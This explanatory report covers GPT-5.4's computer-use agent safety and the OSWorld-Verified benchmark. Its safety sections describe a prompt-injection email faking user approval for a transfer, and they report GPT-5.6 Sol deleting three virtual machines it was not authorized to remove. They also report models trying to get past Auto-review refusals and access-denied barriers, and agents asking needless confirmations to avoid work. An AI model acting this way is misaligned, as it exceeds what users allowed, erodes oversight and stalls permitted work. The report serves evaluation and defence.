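These scores don't measure how well GPT-5.4 follows an unusual developer policy. For example, a company might want the agent to ask before making payments above $200, except to five regular suppliers, and never to ask on its practice site. A model could do well on OpenAI's categories just because it has learned to ask before payments. A better test would give the model the same task under opposite policies and check that it asks under one and continues under the other. OpenAI's card doesn't describe how varied the training policies were, so developers with unusual rules have to test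 them on their own work.

The scores also provide little information about unnecessary questions, though OpenAI has examined these elsewhere. In its analysis of typical ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI counts "requesting unnecessary confirmations" as a form of deceptive behavior. A later test helps explain the label. OpenAI describes the test as looking for agents that use permission requests to avoid tasks they could already do. Later models may also ask more often for better reasons. In its prompting advice for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that the model is more likely to ask when an answer could change the result, and may stop where a user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

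### What does the written policy change?

Stronger evidence about confirmation policies came in September with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace programs for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or accounts, and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI counted how often an agent caused an unintended result, such as a data leak or an unauthorized payment, with and without the confirmation policy in the model's instructions.

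For GPT-5.6 Sol, the overall rate of such results was 18.8% without the policy and 8.0% with it. The policy, a few paragraphs of instructions, made the largest difference for unauthorized transactions, which fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The model still made unauthorized transactions fairly often in this harder setting, although it had scored 0.98 on the simpler test of financial confirmations.

The policy made less difference to GPT-6 Astra, whose overall rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI had also trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions in general, so the policy had fewer errors to prevent. Astra's rate of data leaks rose slightly with the policy, from 4.3% to 4.5%, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

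OpenAI did not include GPT-5.4 in this comparison. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are probably the better guide to GPT-5.4, because the two models are closer in age and scored nearly the same on the older confirmation tests. Those results suggest that GPT-5.4 also depends heavily on the text of its policy, but they can't show how much.

### Deleted files and unfinished work

A confirmation policy helps only if the model identifies an action as risky, so OpenAI also tests whether models avoid accidentally destroying a user's work. These tests mainly involve programming tasks, where the agent and the user may be changing the same files.

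GPT-5.4 scored 0.86 for avoiding destructive actions, about level with GPT-5.3-Codex's 0.88 and well above the 0.76 of GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier programming model. OpenAI later explained that it had tested and released its pre-GPT-5.6 models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting things, so a developer who leaves out such instructions may get somewhat worse results.

In a second test, the agent makes many changes over a long run, then has to undo them without disturbing the user's work. GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work in about half the cases (0.53) and reversed its own changes perfectly in less than a fifth (0.18). This was a large improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex (0.08 and 0.01), but GPT-5.4 was still too unreliable to clean up after itself in a folder that has no backup. GPT-5.5 reversed its changes perfectly about half the time (0.52), but was only slightly better at preserving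 the user's work (0.57).

In July, OpenAI changed the main test by adding a combined score for finishing a difficult task correctly without overwriting the user's data, because an agent can avoid deleting anything by doing nothing useful. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44 on this measure, although their scores for avoidance alone were 0.88 and 0.83. There is no published combined score for GPT-5.4.

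In one incident inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permission it had. The user had authorized it to delete three particular virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. OpenAI says such behavior is rare, but more common in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5.

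Other deletions were accidental results of the model's commands. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in what OpenAI called a handful of cases, when running with full access and no sandbox. A command meant to overwrite `$HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the user's files, wiped the entire home directory, which OpenAI called an "honest mistake". A rule requiring approval for deletions would probably not have helped, because the command wasn't meant to delete anything. A sandbox would have limited the damage.

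### How well does GPT-5.4 resist prompt injection?

Attackers can use prompt injection to try to get around the rule that only the user can give permission. An attacker might write "The account owner has approved this transfer" in an email, hoping the model will accept it as the user's approval and make the transfer without asking.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 against attacks that came through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as email, and attacks in the results of function calls. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of the connector attacks, compared with 97.9% for GPT-5.2, and 97.8% of the function-call attacks, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5.2.

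These figures offer limited reassurance. OpenAI took the test attacks from the same collection of data it used for training, and acknowledges that the results don't show how well the model handles new attacks. The attacks were also in data returned by tools, and OpenAI doesn't describe either test as using screenshots, so the results are only indirect evidence of how an agent would handle a malicious message on a web page.

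For the July card, OpenAI replaced the function-call test with stronger attacks of a similar kind, delivered through both search results and function calls. GPT-5.4 scored 0.697, which means that about 30% of the attacks succeeded. GPT-5.2 scored 0.568 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score in March was therefore due more to an easy test than to the model's resistance to attack.

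Results from the connector test are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 in April, below GPT-5.4's 0.998, but reported 1.000 for the same model in July. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures can change because it uses the latest version of each model. By September, so many models had near-perfect scores that the company retired both tests.

Their replacements include attacks that another AI model generates automatically. In OpenAI's tests with these, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, also tried 1,810 selected attacks on programming, tool use and computer use. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5%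 against Astra. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can plant attacks on many pages and may need only one to succeed.

Instructions alone offer limited protection against prompt injection. In January 2025, OpenAI collected 31 injection scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of Operator. The attacks succeeded in 62% of these scenarios when the model had no protections, 47% when its instructions included warnings, and 23% when the model had its full set of protections. GPT-5.4 is a very different model, but developers would still be unwise to rely on a paragraph about prompt injection in their developer message.

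### Can a developer loosen the rules too far?

Developers who can change the confirmation policy can also weaken it. Asking fewer questions makes a product feel faster, which benefits the developer, but the user has to deal with the mistake if the agent books the wrong date. Users may not know which rules the developer has chosen. When OpenAI first sold its computer-use model to developers in March 2025, it warned of a related risk, that being able to change the model's system messages made it easier to get around the model's restrictions.

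In the workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended results more than twice as often without the confirmation policy. That comparison is with no policy at all, so it overstates what most developers would risk by dropping a few questions. It still suggests that the wording of the developer message deserves as much testing as the rest of the product.

OpenAI's main safeguard is to rank its platform policy above the developer's. This protects users from a careless developer, but only for the actions that the policy covers, and only if the model follows the ranking. By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. There is no such figure for GPT-5.4, and the test covers users who defy the developer or the platform, not developers whose policies conflict with OpenAI's.

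A developer can also set restrictions that don't depend on the model's judgment. Besides isolation, OpenAI recommends an allow list, which names the websites and actions the agent may use and blocks everything else. For the venue booking, the events company could limit the browser to the venue's site, give the agent a payment card with a $500 limit, and program the harness to hold any click on "Pay" until the customer approves it. These restrictions would work even if the model failed to ask or followed a prompt injection, but they wouldn't stop it from booking the wrong date on the venue's site.

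A second model can also check the first. In Codex, a system called Auto-review can block certain risky commands and tell the agent not to try anything similar. When OpenAI tested how agents react to such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a related test, the agents met obstacles such as an "access denied" error, mostly in low-stakes situations. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Barriers have to be technically sound because some models will try to get around them.

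Outside restrictions protect well against the model's mistakes but less well against careless developers, because with GPT-5.4 the developer chooses both the restrictions and the confirmation policy. Later products gave some of this control to the organizations that use the agents. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with access off by default for large organizations. It also describes controls over which websites and desktop programs the agent may use, whether it can upload or download files, and when a person must confirm an action.

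## What does OSWorld-Verified test?

OSWorld-Verified is a set of mostly short tasks on a Linux desktop, such as deleting a website's cookies, adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. An agent attempts each task in a virtual machine, and a script then checks the machine to determine whether the agent succeeded. The test is a repaired version of OSWorld, which researchers from the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions released in April 2024. The Hong Kong group still maintains it.

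### 369 tasks in Ubuntu

The benchmark has 369 tasks, all in Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Xie, Zhang and colleagues chose Ubuntu because they could share it and its free applications without copyright problems (*OSWorld*, 2024). Windows ran on about 70% of desktop computers in 2023 and Linux on about 3%, so most office workers would do the same jobs in other programs. The researchers also adapted 43 tasks for Windows, but these don't count toward the score.

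Many of the tasks come from questions and tutorials on sites such as Reddit, Stack Overflow, WikiHow and YouTube. The researchers took another 84 from earlier benchmarks. They found few online examples that combined several programs, so they made up many of those themselves. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the collection. A typical task took an hour to set up and two more to write its checker, the script that determines whether the agent succeeded. The checkers use 134 functions because checking a spreadsheet requires different tests from checking a browser setting.

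| Software | Tasks | Impossible tasks | What the checker usually examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 46 | 3 | The browser's state, read through Playwright |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 | The finished file |
| LibreOffice Impress (presentations) | 47 | 0 | The finished file |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 | The finished file |
| GIMP (image editing) | 26 | 10 | The finished image or GIMP's settings |
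| VS Code (programming) | 23 | 5 | Files or the program's settings |
| VLC (video and music) | 17 | 3 | Output files or the player's settings and status |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 | The user's mail profile, or the text of an open draft |
| Ubuntu itself | 24 | 5 | System settings and files |
| Several applications | 101 | 1 | Depends on the applications |

Tasks that use several applications make up 27% of the test. In one, the agent has to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts.

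Thirty tasks are impossible because they require a feature that the software has dropped or never had. In one, the agent must convert a raw photograph in GIMP, which can't open such files without an extra program. The agent gets full marks if it reports that it can't do the task. Recognizing impossible tasks is useful, since an agent that never gives up may change many settings in search of an option that doesn't exist. But the scoring also rewards giving up too early. An agent that declared every task impossible would score about 8%, which is more than most of the models scored in the original study.

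Some scores cover only 361 of the 369 tasks. The other eight require Google Drive, which may block a login from an unfamiliar network address. According to the benchmark's website, *OSWorld*, testers may either fix these tasks by hand or leave them out, and should report which they did. Leaving them out has little effect on the score. An agent that completed 75.0% of the 361 tasks and failed the other eight would score 73.4% on the full set.

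### Deleting Amazon's cookies

One Chrome task, in which the agent must delete Amazon's cookies, shows how the test works. The harness first restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of the computer's complete state, so that every agent starts with the same machine. It then follows the setup steps in the task's file, which can download documents, launch programs and open web pages. Many tasks start in the middle of someone's work, with a half-finished document on the screen. For this one, Chrome must already hold the Amazon cookies when the agent starts.

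The user asks the agent for help "getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The user doesn't mention cookies, so the agent has to work out what "tracking things" means. Xie and colleagues included such phrasing to test whether agents understand people who don't know the technical terms.

The harness also sends a screenshot, by default 1920 × 1080 pixels, and testers may add the accessibility tree or use it instead.

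The agent might now open Chrome's menu, choose "Settings", find the page listing data stored by websites, search for "amazon" and click the delete button. In the original harness, it writes each action as a line of PyAutoGUI code, such as a click at (300, 540). The loop continues until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or uses up its step budget, which was 15 actions in the original study.

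The checker then collects the browser's cookies from the virtual machine and checks for any from amazon.com. The agent gets 1 point if none remain and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues give a simplified, three-line version of the checker.

### Only the end state counts

The checker doesn't examine how the agent completed the task, so it would accept the same result if the agent had used a different menu or deleted the cookies with a command. This is an advantage over older tests that compared an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, because those tests marked down correct solutions that the demonstrator hadn't used.

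However, the checker can miss damage. Judging by the simplified version, an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would also pass, even though this would log the user out of many other websites. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that their checkers do little to catch unnecessary harmful actions, and wrote that they had found no efficient way to detect side effects on a whole computer.

An agent can also pass while ignoring part of its instructions. In the original study, an agent asked to cut a clip from a video with GIMP used a command-line program instead. Checkers vary from task to task in how strict they are about such shortcuts.

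Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the agent stays within its step budget. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate would take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds.

The test also doesn't measure whether an agent asks for permission when it should. Under OpenAI's recommended rules, an agent should ask before deleting the Amazon cookies. The basic OSWorld loop has no user to answer, so an agent that stopped to ask would fail unless the harness sent an approval.

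Most tasks are scored either 0 or 1, but some checkers give partial credit, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld*, an entry in a database of test results, notes. The success rate is the average of these scores. For example, an agent with full marks on 270 of 361 tasks and half marks on two others would score 271 ÷ 361, or 75.1%.

Some tasks have several acceptable results. According to the guide to task files on the OSWorld documentation site, a task can list three reference documents and give full marks for matching any of them. Even a simple result can be awkward to check. In the guide's main example, the agent has to save a blog post as a PDF with no margins and the default file name. The checker makes its own PDF from the live page and compares the two, so the task still works if the blogger edits the text. But the checker looks for one particular file name, which Chrome takes from the page's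 title. If the blogger changed the title, an agent that followed the instructions perfectly would probably fail.

### Why OSWorld needed repairs

The team had checked the tasks four times before releasing them, yet by July 2025 it had collected about 300 reports of problems. Many of the problems came from changes outside the benchmark. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the account of the repairs by Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, mentions a car-rental site that introduced CAPTCHAs and an internet speed test that removed the export button one task depended on. Other websites blocked automated visitors or redesigned their pages, so that checkers could no longer find the elements they needed to read. Because of such changes, an agent could fail a task in 2025 that it would have completed in 2024.

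Other faults had been there from the start. In one task, the agent has to paste a picture "where my cursor is located" in a document. The harness positions the cursor by pressing the down-arrow key eight times, but this works only if LibreOffice has finished loading. On a slow computer, the agent could begin with the cursor in the wrong place, so the speed of the tester's machine could affect the model's score.

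Many instructions were ambiguous. One task called for a green background without specifying a shade, and another called for double-spacing the first two paragraphs without specifying how to treat the blank line between them. Some checkers accepted only one of several reasonable answers. The researchers had also marked a few tasks as impossible and then found that agents could do them. One was changing the background of VS Code, which the program's own settings don't allow but an extension does.

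About ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs. Where possible, they changed the checker rather than the task to keep new scores comparable with old ones. They made checkers ignore harmless differences, such as a missing dollar sign in a column of prices, and added more accepted answers. Some checkers now examine a page's address instead of its HTML, which changes more often. Comparisons of text documents can now return a score between 0 and 1.

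The team rewrote a task only when it saw no alternative. It moved a ticket-buying task from SeatGeek to Ticketek because SeatGeek blocked agents, and gave booking tasks a longer range of dates. It also added phrases such as "using only built-in features" to some instructions, which rules out workarounds like the VS Code extension.

The group also moved its testing from local machines to Amazon's cloud service, where it can run up to 50 virtual machines at once. A full test now takes less than an hour instead of more than ten. Shared cloud machines make it less likely that one agent will do worse than another just because its computer was slow. Testers can still use their own machines, though, so the move doesn't guarantee equal conditions.

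Several companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, reported the problems. These companies run the test often and are well placed to notice its faults. But they have more reason to report correct work that a checker rejected than bad work that it accepted, so the repairs may have removed more unfair failures than undeserved passes.

"Verified" refers to the repaired tasks and doesn't mean someone has checked every published score. A company can run OSWorld-Verified itself and announce the result. To appear on the official verified leaderboard, the company must let XLANG Lab run its agent or, if the lab considers it trustworthy, share the records of its own run.

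### How long are the tasks?

Most OSWorld tasks are short. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each of the 369 tasks, counting a click, a text entry or a keyboard command as one step. Using these counts, the research group Epoch AI found that most tasks take fewer than ten steps, with a median of six. One six-step task is to make the background of an image green in GIMP, where the image is already open.

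About 12% of the tasks take more than 20 steps, and only 5% take more than 50. One of the longest, at 104 steps, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet. Spreadsheet tasks and tasks that use several applications tend to be longer.

Abhyankar and colleagues examined 16 agents in 2025 and found that even the leading ones took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. The agents explored the wrong menus, missed buttons and had to recover from their mistakes. Because agents take these extra steps, testers often allow 50 or 100 steps for tasks that a person could finish in six. The researchers also marked which actions an agent could take from a single screenshot. GPT-5.4 can send such actions in one batch, which saves time but doesn't earn extra points.

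### Epoch AI's review of every task

Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark after the July 2025 repairs, when the best agents scored almost 70%. One researcher read and classified all 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive, and a second independently assessed a random sample. Most of the published percentages account for how often the two agreed. The percentages are careful estimates, but they depend on judgments about what counts as a serious error or a necessary click.

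The reviewers found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal, a window for typed commands. Some of these are terminal tasks by design, such as force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. In others, a person would probably use the mouse but doesn't have to. For example, the agent can install a VS Code extension through the program's menus or with one command.

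In a further 30% of the tasks, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands or Python scripts. In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but an agent can identify the open file and edit it with a few lines of Python.

An agent limited to the mouse and keyboard can still take these shortcuts, because it can open a terminal on the desktop and type commands. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python libraries for spreadsheets during a task, and found other models doing similar things even when their harness gave them no separate tool for running code. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.4 through screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions, but the model may still have completed some tasks by running code instead of clicking through menus.

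Interpreting the instructions can be harder than operating the software. In one task, the agent has to "align" text boxes on three slides, which could mean moving the boxes or changing the alignment of the text inside them. On two of the slides, the box belongs to a group, which makes the request even less clear. One reviewer considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer, which was to align the text in the top box only. People give vague instructions at work too, so the difficulty is realistic, but an agent can fail such a task even if it is capable of using the program.

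### Faulty tasks and wrong verdicts

According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the tasks contain errors serious enough to make them invalid, a rate it considers normal for an AI benchmark. Some tasks have the wrong reference answer. In one, the agent must calculate a price from a table, and the reference answer is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30" list of films that the reviewers couldn't identify.

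Some checkers are too strict. In one task, the user asks for cars available at Boston's Logan Airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The user doesn't specify a time, but the checker requires noon on both days. An agent that chose 10 a.m. would fail despite doing what the user asked.

Other checkers are too lax. In one task, a spreadsheet is magnified to 260% and the user wants to zoom out "a little bit". The checker tests only whether the zoom level went down, so an agent could reduce the sheet to an unreadable 10% and still pass.

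Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible without any change to the benchmark. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York next weekend. The checking script follows an exact path through the HTML of TripAdvisor's page, so even a small redesign could make the task unsolvable.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, examined 57 recorded failures from three agents' runs of OSWorld-Verified to see how often agents were wrongly marked as failing. Two AI models reviewed the screenshots and actions from each attempt, and two groups of people reviewed every case on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of the others. The audit concluded that ten of the 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight cases the agent had completed the task but the checker had rejected it, and in two the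 task itself was broken. One of the broken tasks asks for the battery level to appear on the screen, but the virtual machine has no battery.

With only 57 cases, the true share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. If checkers rejected correct work as often among GPT-5.4's failures as they did in this sample (8 of 57, or 14%), its score of 75.0% would be about 3.5 points too low. That share could easily be higher for GPT-5.4, because a stronger agent makes fewer real mistakes while the faulty checkers stay the same. But Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they didn't measure how often lax checkers inflate the score by passing bad work.

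### What does a high score show?

An agent with a high score can do many simple, realistic jobs in common open-source programs, often from casually worded instructions. Epoch AI found the tasks relevant to ordinary computer work, although most are only a small part of a larger job. Its reviewers weren't very worried that the benchmark uses Linux, partly because there is some evidence that training on one operating system helps a model with another. They also suspected that the major developers train their models on data from all available operating systems. If developers concentrated on the more popular ones, OSWorld might understate what an agent can do in Windows.

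The score is weaker evidence of skill with a mouse, because a model could raise its score by getting better at Python, or at guessing what a vague instruction means, without clicking more accurately. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a spreadsheet filled in, but it matters a great deal to a company whose old accounting program has no command line and no files that a script can edit.

The faulty tasks also make very high scores hard to interpret. By August 2026 the top score was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings. If about a tenth of the tasks are still invalid, the test has little room to measure improvement beyond that level. However, an agent can pass some invalid tasks, so 90% isn't a strict upper limit.

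An agent could in principle cheat by searching for the finished file online and downloading it, because the tasks and many of the reference files are public and the virtual machines are connected to the internet. Epoch AI knew of no case in which a model had done this.

### Should the test keep changing?

XLANG Lab has continued to edit OSWorld since July 2025. Its main argument is that the test would change even if the files didn't, because websites change. Without official repairs, the group says, testers tend to fix problems privately, and some modify tasks to get higher scores. Each laboratory then has its own version of the benchmark, so nobody can compare the results. XLANG Lab would prefer everyone to report faults and run their agents on a common platform.

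Epoch AI praises this work but objects that it makes scores harder to compare over time. When the maintainers fix a task that was impossible by mistake, later agents can pass it, so scores rise even if the agents are no better. Between the July release and the review, the maintainers changed about 10% of the instructions. XLANG Lab says it changed task descriptions in the July release only when absolutely necessary, while Epoch AI says the release updated most of them. Epoch AI may have counted small wording changes that the maintainers thought unimportant.

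Both sides have a point, and numbered versions would address most of Epoch AI's objection. The maintainers could keep fixing the test, and anyone who published a score could say which version they used. Researchers could then run old and new agents on the same version, at least for the tasks that don't depend on live websites. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests published by the UK government, includes a version of OSWorld that has used one fixed copy of the OSWorld code since March 2026. But it supports only 246 of the 369 tasks and leaves out Chrome, so its scores aren't comparable with the official ones. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark with much longer tasks.

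The edits matter more when two scores are close. Changes to 10% of the tasks could add at most ten points, and only if every change turned a failure into a pass, so they couldn't account for the gap of almost 28 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But a gap of two or three points is only about ten tasks, and if the two scores come from different months, repairs to the test could produce that difference by themselves.

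## How does 75.0% compare with other AI agents?

On 5 March 2026, GPT-5.4's 75.0% was the highest OSWorld-Verified score that any company had published for a general-purpose model. OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were close behind, at 74.0% and 72.7%. GPT-5.4 was much further ahead of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's previous general model, but GPT-5.3-Codex had made almost all of that gain a month earlier.

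### From 12% to 75% in two years

The best agent in the original OSWorld study, in April 2024, worked from the accessibility tree and completed 12.24% of the tasks. Agents that, like GPT-5.4, had only screenshots completed 5% to 6%.

The systems tested since then include general models, specialized models and agentic frameworks. Xie and colleagues call a model "general" if operating a computer is one of many things it can do, and "specialized" if its developers trained it specifically for computer use. An agentic framework combines one or more models in a fixed workflow. Often a general model plans the work and a smaller one finds the buttons on the screen.

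Developers reported most of the scores below themselves, and Steel.dev collects many of these on a public leaderboard. The rest come from the benchmark's official leaderboard, as Yutori reproduced it in August 2026. A dash means the score came without that detail.

| Date | System | Type | Step budget | OSWorld version | Score | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr. 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | General model | 15 | Original | 12.24% | OSWorld study |
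| Oct. 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | – | Original | 14.9% (22.0% with more steps) | Developer |
| Jan. 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Specialized model | – | Original | 38.1% | Developer |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | General model | 50 | Verified | 43.9% | Official |
| Aug. 2025 | CoACT-1 | Framework | 150 | Verified | 60.76% | Official |
| Sept. 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General model | 100 | Verified | 61.4% | Developer |
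| Oct. 2025 | OSAgent | Specialized model | – | – | 76.26% | Developer |
| Nov. 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | General model | – | Verified | 66.3% | Developer |
| Dec. 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts | Framework | 100 | Verified | 72.6% | Official |
| Feb. 2026 | GPT-5.2 | General model | – | Verified | 37.9% (47.3% in March) | Developer |
| Feb. 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming model | – | Verified | 64.7% (74.0% in March) | Developer |
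| Feb. 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | – | Verified | 72.7% | Developer |
| Feb. 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | Framework | 100 | Verified | 74.5% | Official |
| Mar. 2026 | GPT-5.4 | General model | – | Verified | 75.0% | Developer |

The early rows are only roughly comparable with the later ones because the test changed. Anthropic used the original test for its models before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, from then on. One pair of scores suggests that the repairs didn't change results dramatically. With a limit of 50 steps, Computer-Using Agent scored 32.6% on the original test, and its developer version, computer-use-preview, scored 31.3% on OSWorld-Verified, although the two models may not have been identical.

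The step budget can make a much bigger difference. On the official leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model without special training for computer use, rose from 9.1% with 15 steps to 23.0% with 100. But extra steps don't help every agent. Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50, and computer-use-preview leveled off at about 31%.

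In its announcement of GPT-5.4, OpenAI didn't give a step budget or say how many times it had run the test. It did say that the model ran at "xhigh", the highest setting for how long it reasons before answering, and in a research environment whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. GPT-5.4 may not do as well at a lower setting, which a developer might choose to save time or money.

Developers' scores can still be close to the official ones. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over four runs with 100 steps, and the official run a month later gave 62.9%. GPT-5.4 had no entry on the official leaderboard in August, so there is no official score to compare with its 75.0%.

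### GPT-5.3-Codex and the nine-point jump

GPT-5.3-Codex is the most informative comparison because OpenAI built both models and released them four weeks apart. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported a score of 64.7%. In March, OpenAI raised this to 74.0% and explained in a footnote that a new API setting had preserved the original resolution of the screenshots.

The model was the same, so the extra 9.3 points, or about 34 more tasks out of 361, came from how it received images, unless something else changed that OpenAI didn't mention.

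The size of the effect is surprising because, at OSWorld's default screen size of 1920 × 1080, the older limits in one version of OpenAI's guide would have shrunk each side of the screenshot by only about 14%. OpenAI may have used a larger screen, on which the model would have lost more detail. Or full-size screenshots may have removed errors in converting the model's coordinates to positions on the screen. OpenAI didn't publish the screen size, so it's hard to choose between these explanations.

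After the correction, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.3-Codex by one point, or about four tasks. From the February announcement alone, the lead would have appeared to be more than ten points.

### How much of the gain over GPT-5.2 came from images?

OpenAI mainly compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, which GPT-5.4 beat by 27.7 percentage points, or 100 of the 361 tasks. GPT-5.2's score had also risen since February, but OpenAI added no footnote explaining why.

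| Model | Score published in February | Score published in March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 47.3% | +9.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 74.0% | +9.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 75.0% | – |

The two increases are almost identical, so OpenAI probably retested both models with full-size screenshots. If so, GPT-5.2 had the same advantage as GPT-5.4, and image size explains none of the 27.7-point gap directly. But OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.2 with reduced screenshots both times, and its score may have risen for another reason, such as a better harness. In that case, image size might explain about nine points of the gap, and other factors would explain the remaining 18 or 19. A change in reasoning effort probably does not explain the rise, because OpenAI gives xhigh for both sets of results.

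In either case, most of the gain must have come from the models or their harnesses. GPT-5.3-Codex had already gained 26.7 of the 27.7 points, so the training OpenAI added for GPT-5.4 can't have made much difference to this score. It may have helped with other things that OSWorld-Verified doesn't measure, such as switching between code and screenshots.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4's computer use builds on better general visual perception. On MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning about images, GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 79.5%. On OmniDocBench, which tests how accurately a model reads documents, the average error fell from 0.140 to 0.109. These published improvements are small compared with a gain of 100 desktop tasks, so more specific skills, such as grounding and recovering from a wrong click, probably contributed more.

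When XLANG Lab retested the leading models in July 2025, it attributed their success mainly to training on large collections of recordings of people using computers. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-5.4's training to show whether the same is true of that model.

An unsuitable harness may also have lowered GPT-5.2's score. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a list of published results, has a February 2026 entry of 8.6% for GPT-5.2 at xhigh, while OpenAI got 37.9% from the same model at the same setting. The lower score probably reflects how someone connected the model to the computer more than the model's ability.

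A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of screenshot size from that of the model. A tester would run GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same tasks, in the same harness and with the same step budget, once with full-size screenshots and once with smaller ones. Comparing the models at each size would show how much the newer model had improved, and comparing the sizes for each model would show how much screenshot size mattered. If GPT-5.4 benefited more than GPT-5.2 from full-size screenshots, that would mean training had taught it to use the extra detail, and neither the model nor the screenshot size alone would explain the whole improvement.

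The tester would need to shrink the smaller screenshots before sending them, and to run each combination several times to average out luck.

Even this experiment couldn't separate the effect of computer-use training from that of general improvements in reasoning. OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the computer-use examples and one without. A test of grounding alone would be much cheaper and would answer part of the question. OpenAI has since published results on one such test, ScreenSpot-Pro, reporting 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Its announcement of GPT-5.4 included no such score.

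### How large is the sampling error?

A model that scores 75.0% on one set of tasks might score somewhat more or less on another set of the same kind. If *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 361) ≈ 0.023,

or about 2.3 percentage points. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives about 70.5% to 79.5%. Using all 369 tasks would make almost no difference.

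The formula assumes that every task is scored 0 or 1, that success on one task is independent of success on the others, and that the 361 tasks are a random sample of a larger collection. None of these assumptions is quite true. A few tasks give partial credit, which slightly reduces the variation. An agent that misunderstands LibreOffice's menus may fail several spreadsheet tasks for the same reason, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The tasks were also chosen deliberately, so the range can't show how well GPT-5.4 would do on office work in general. The range also doesn't account for faulty checkers.

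Repeating the same tasks should produce less variation, because their difficulty stays the same. Simular's Agent S3 framework averaged 62.6% over ten official runs with GPT-5, and the standard deviation was 1.5 points. With Claude Opus 4.5, it was 1.1 points over five runs. The official leaderboard lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for most other systems, but only because they ran once.

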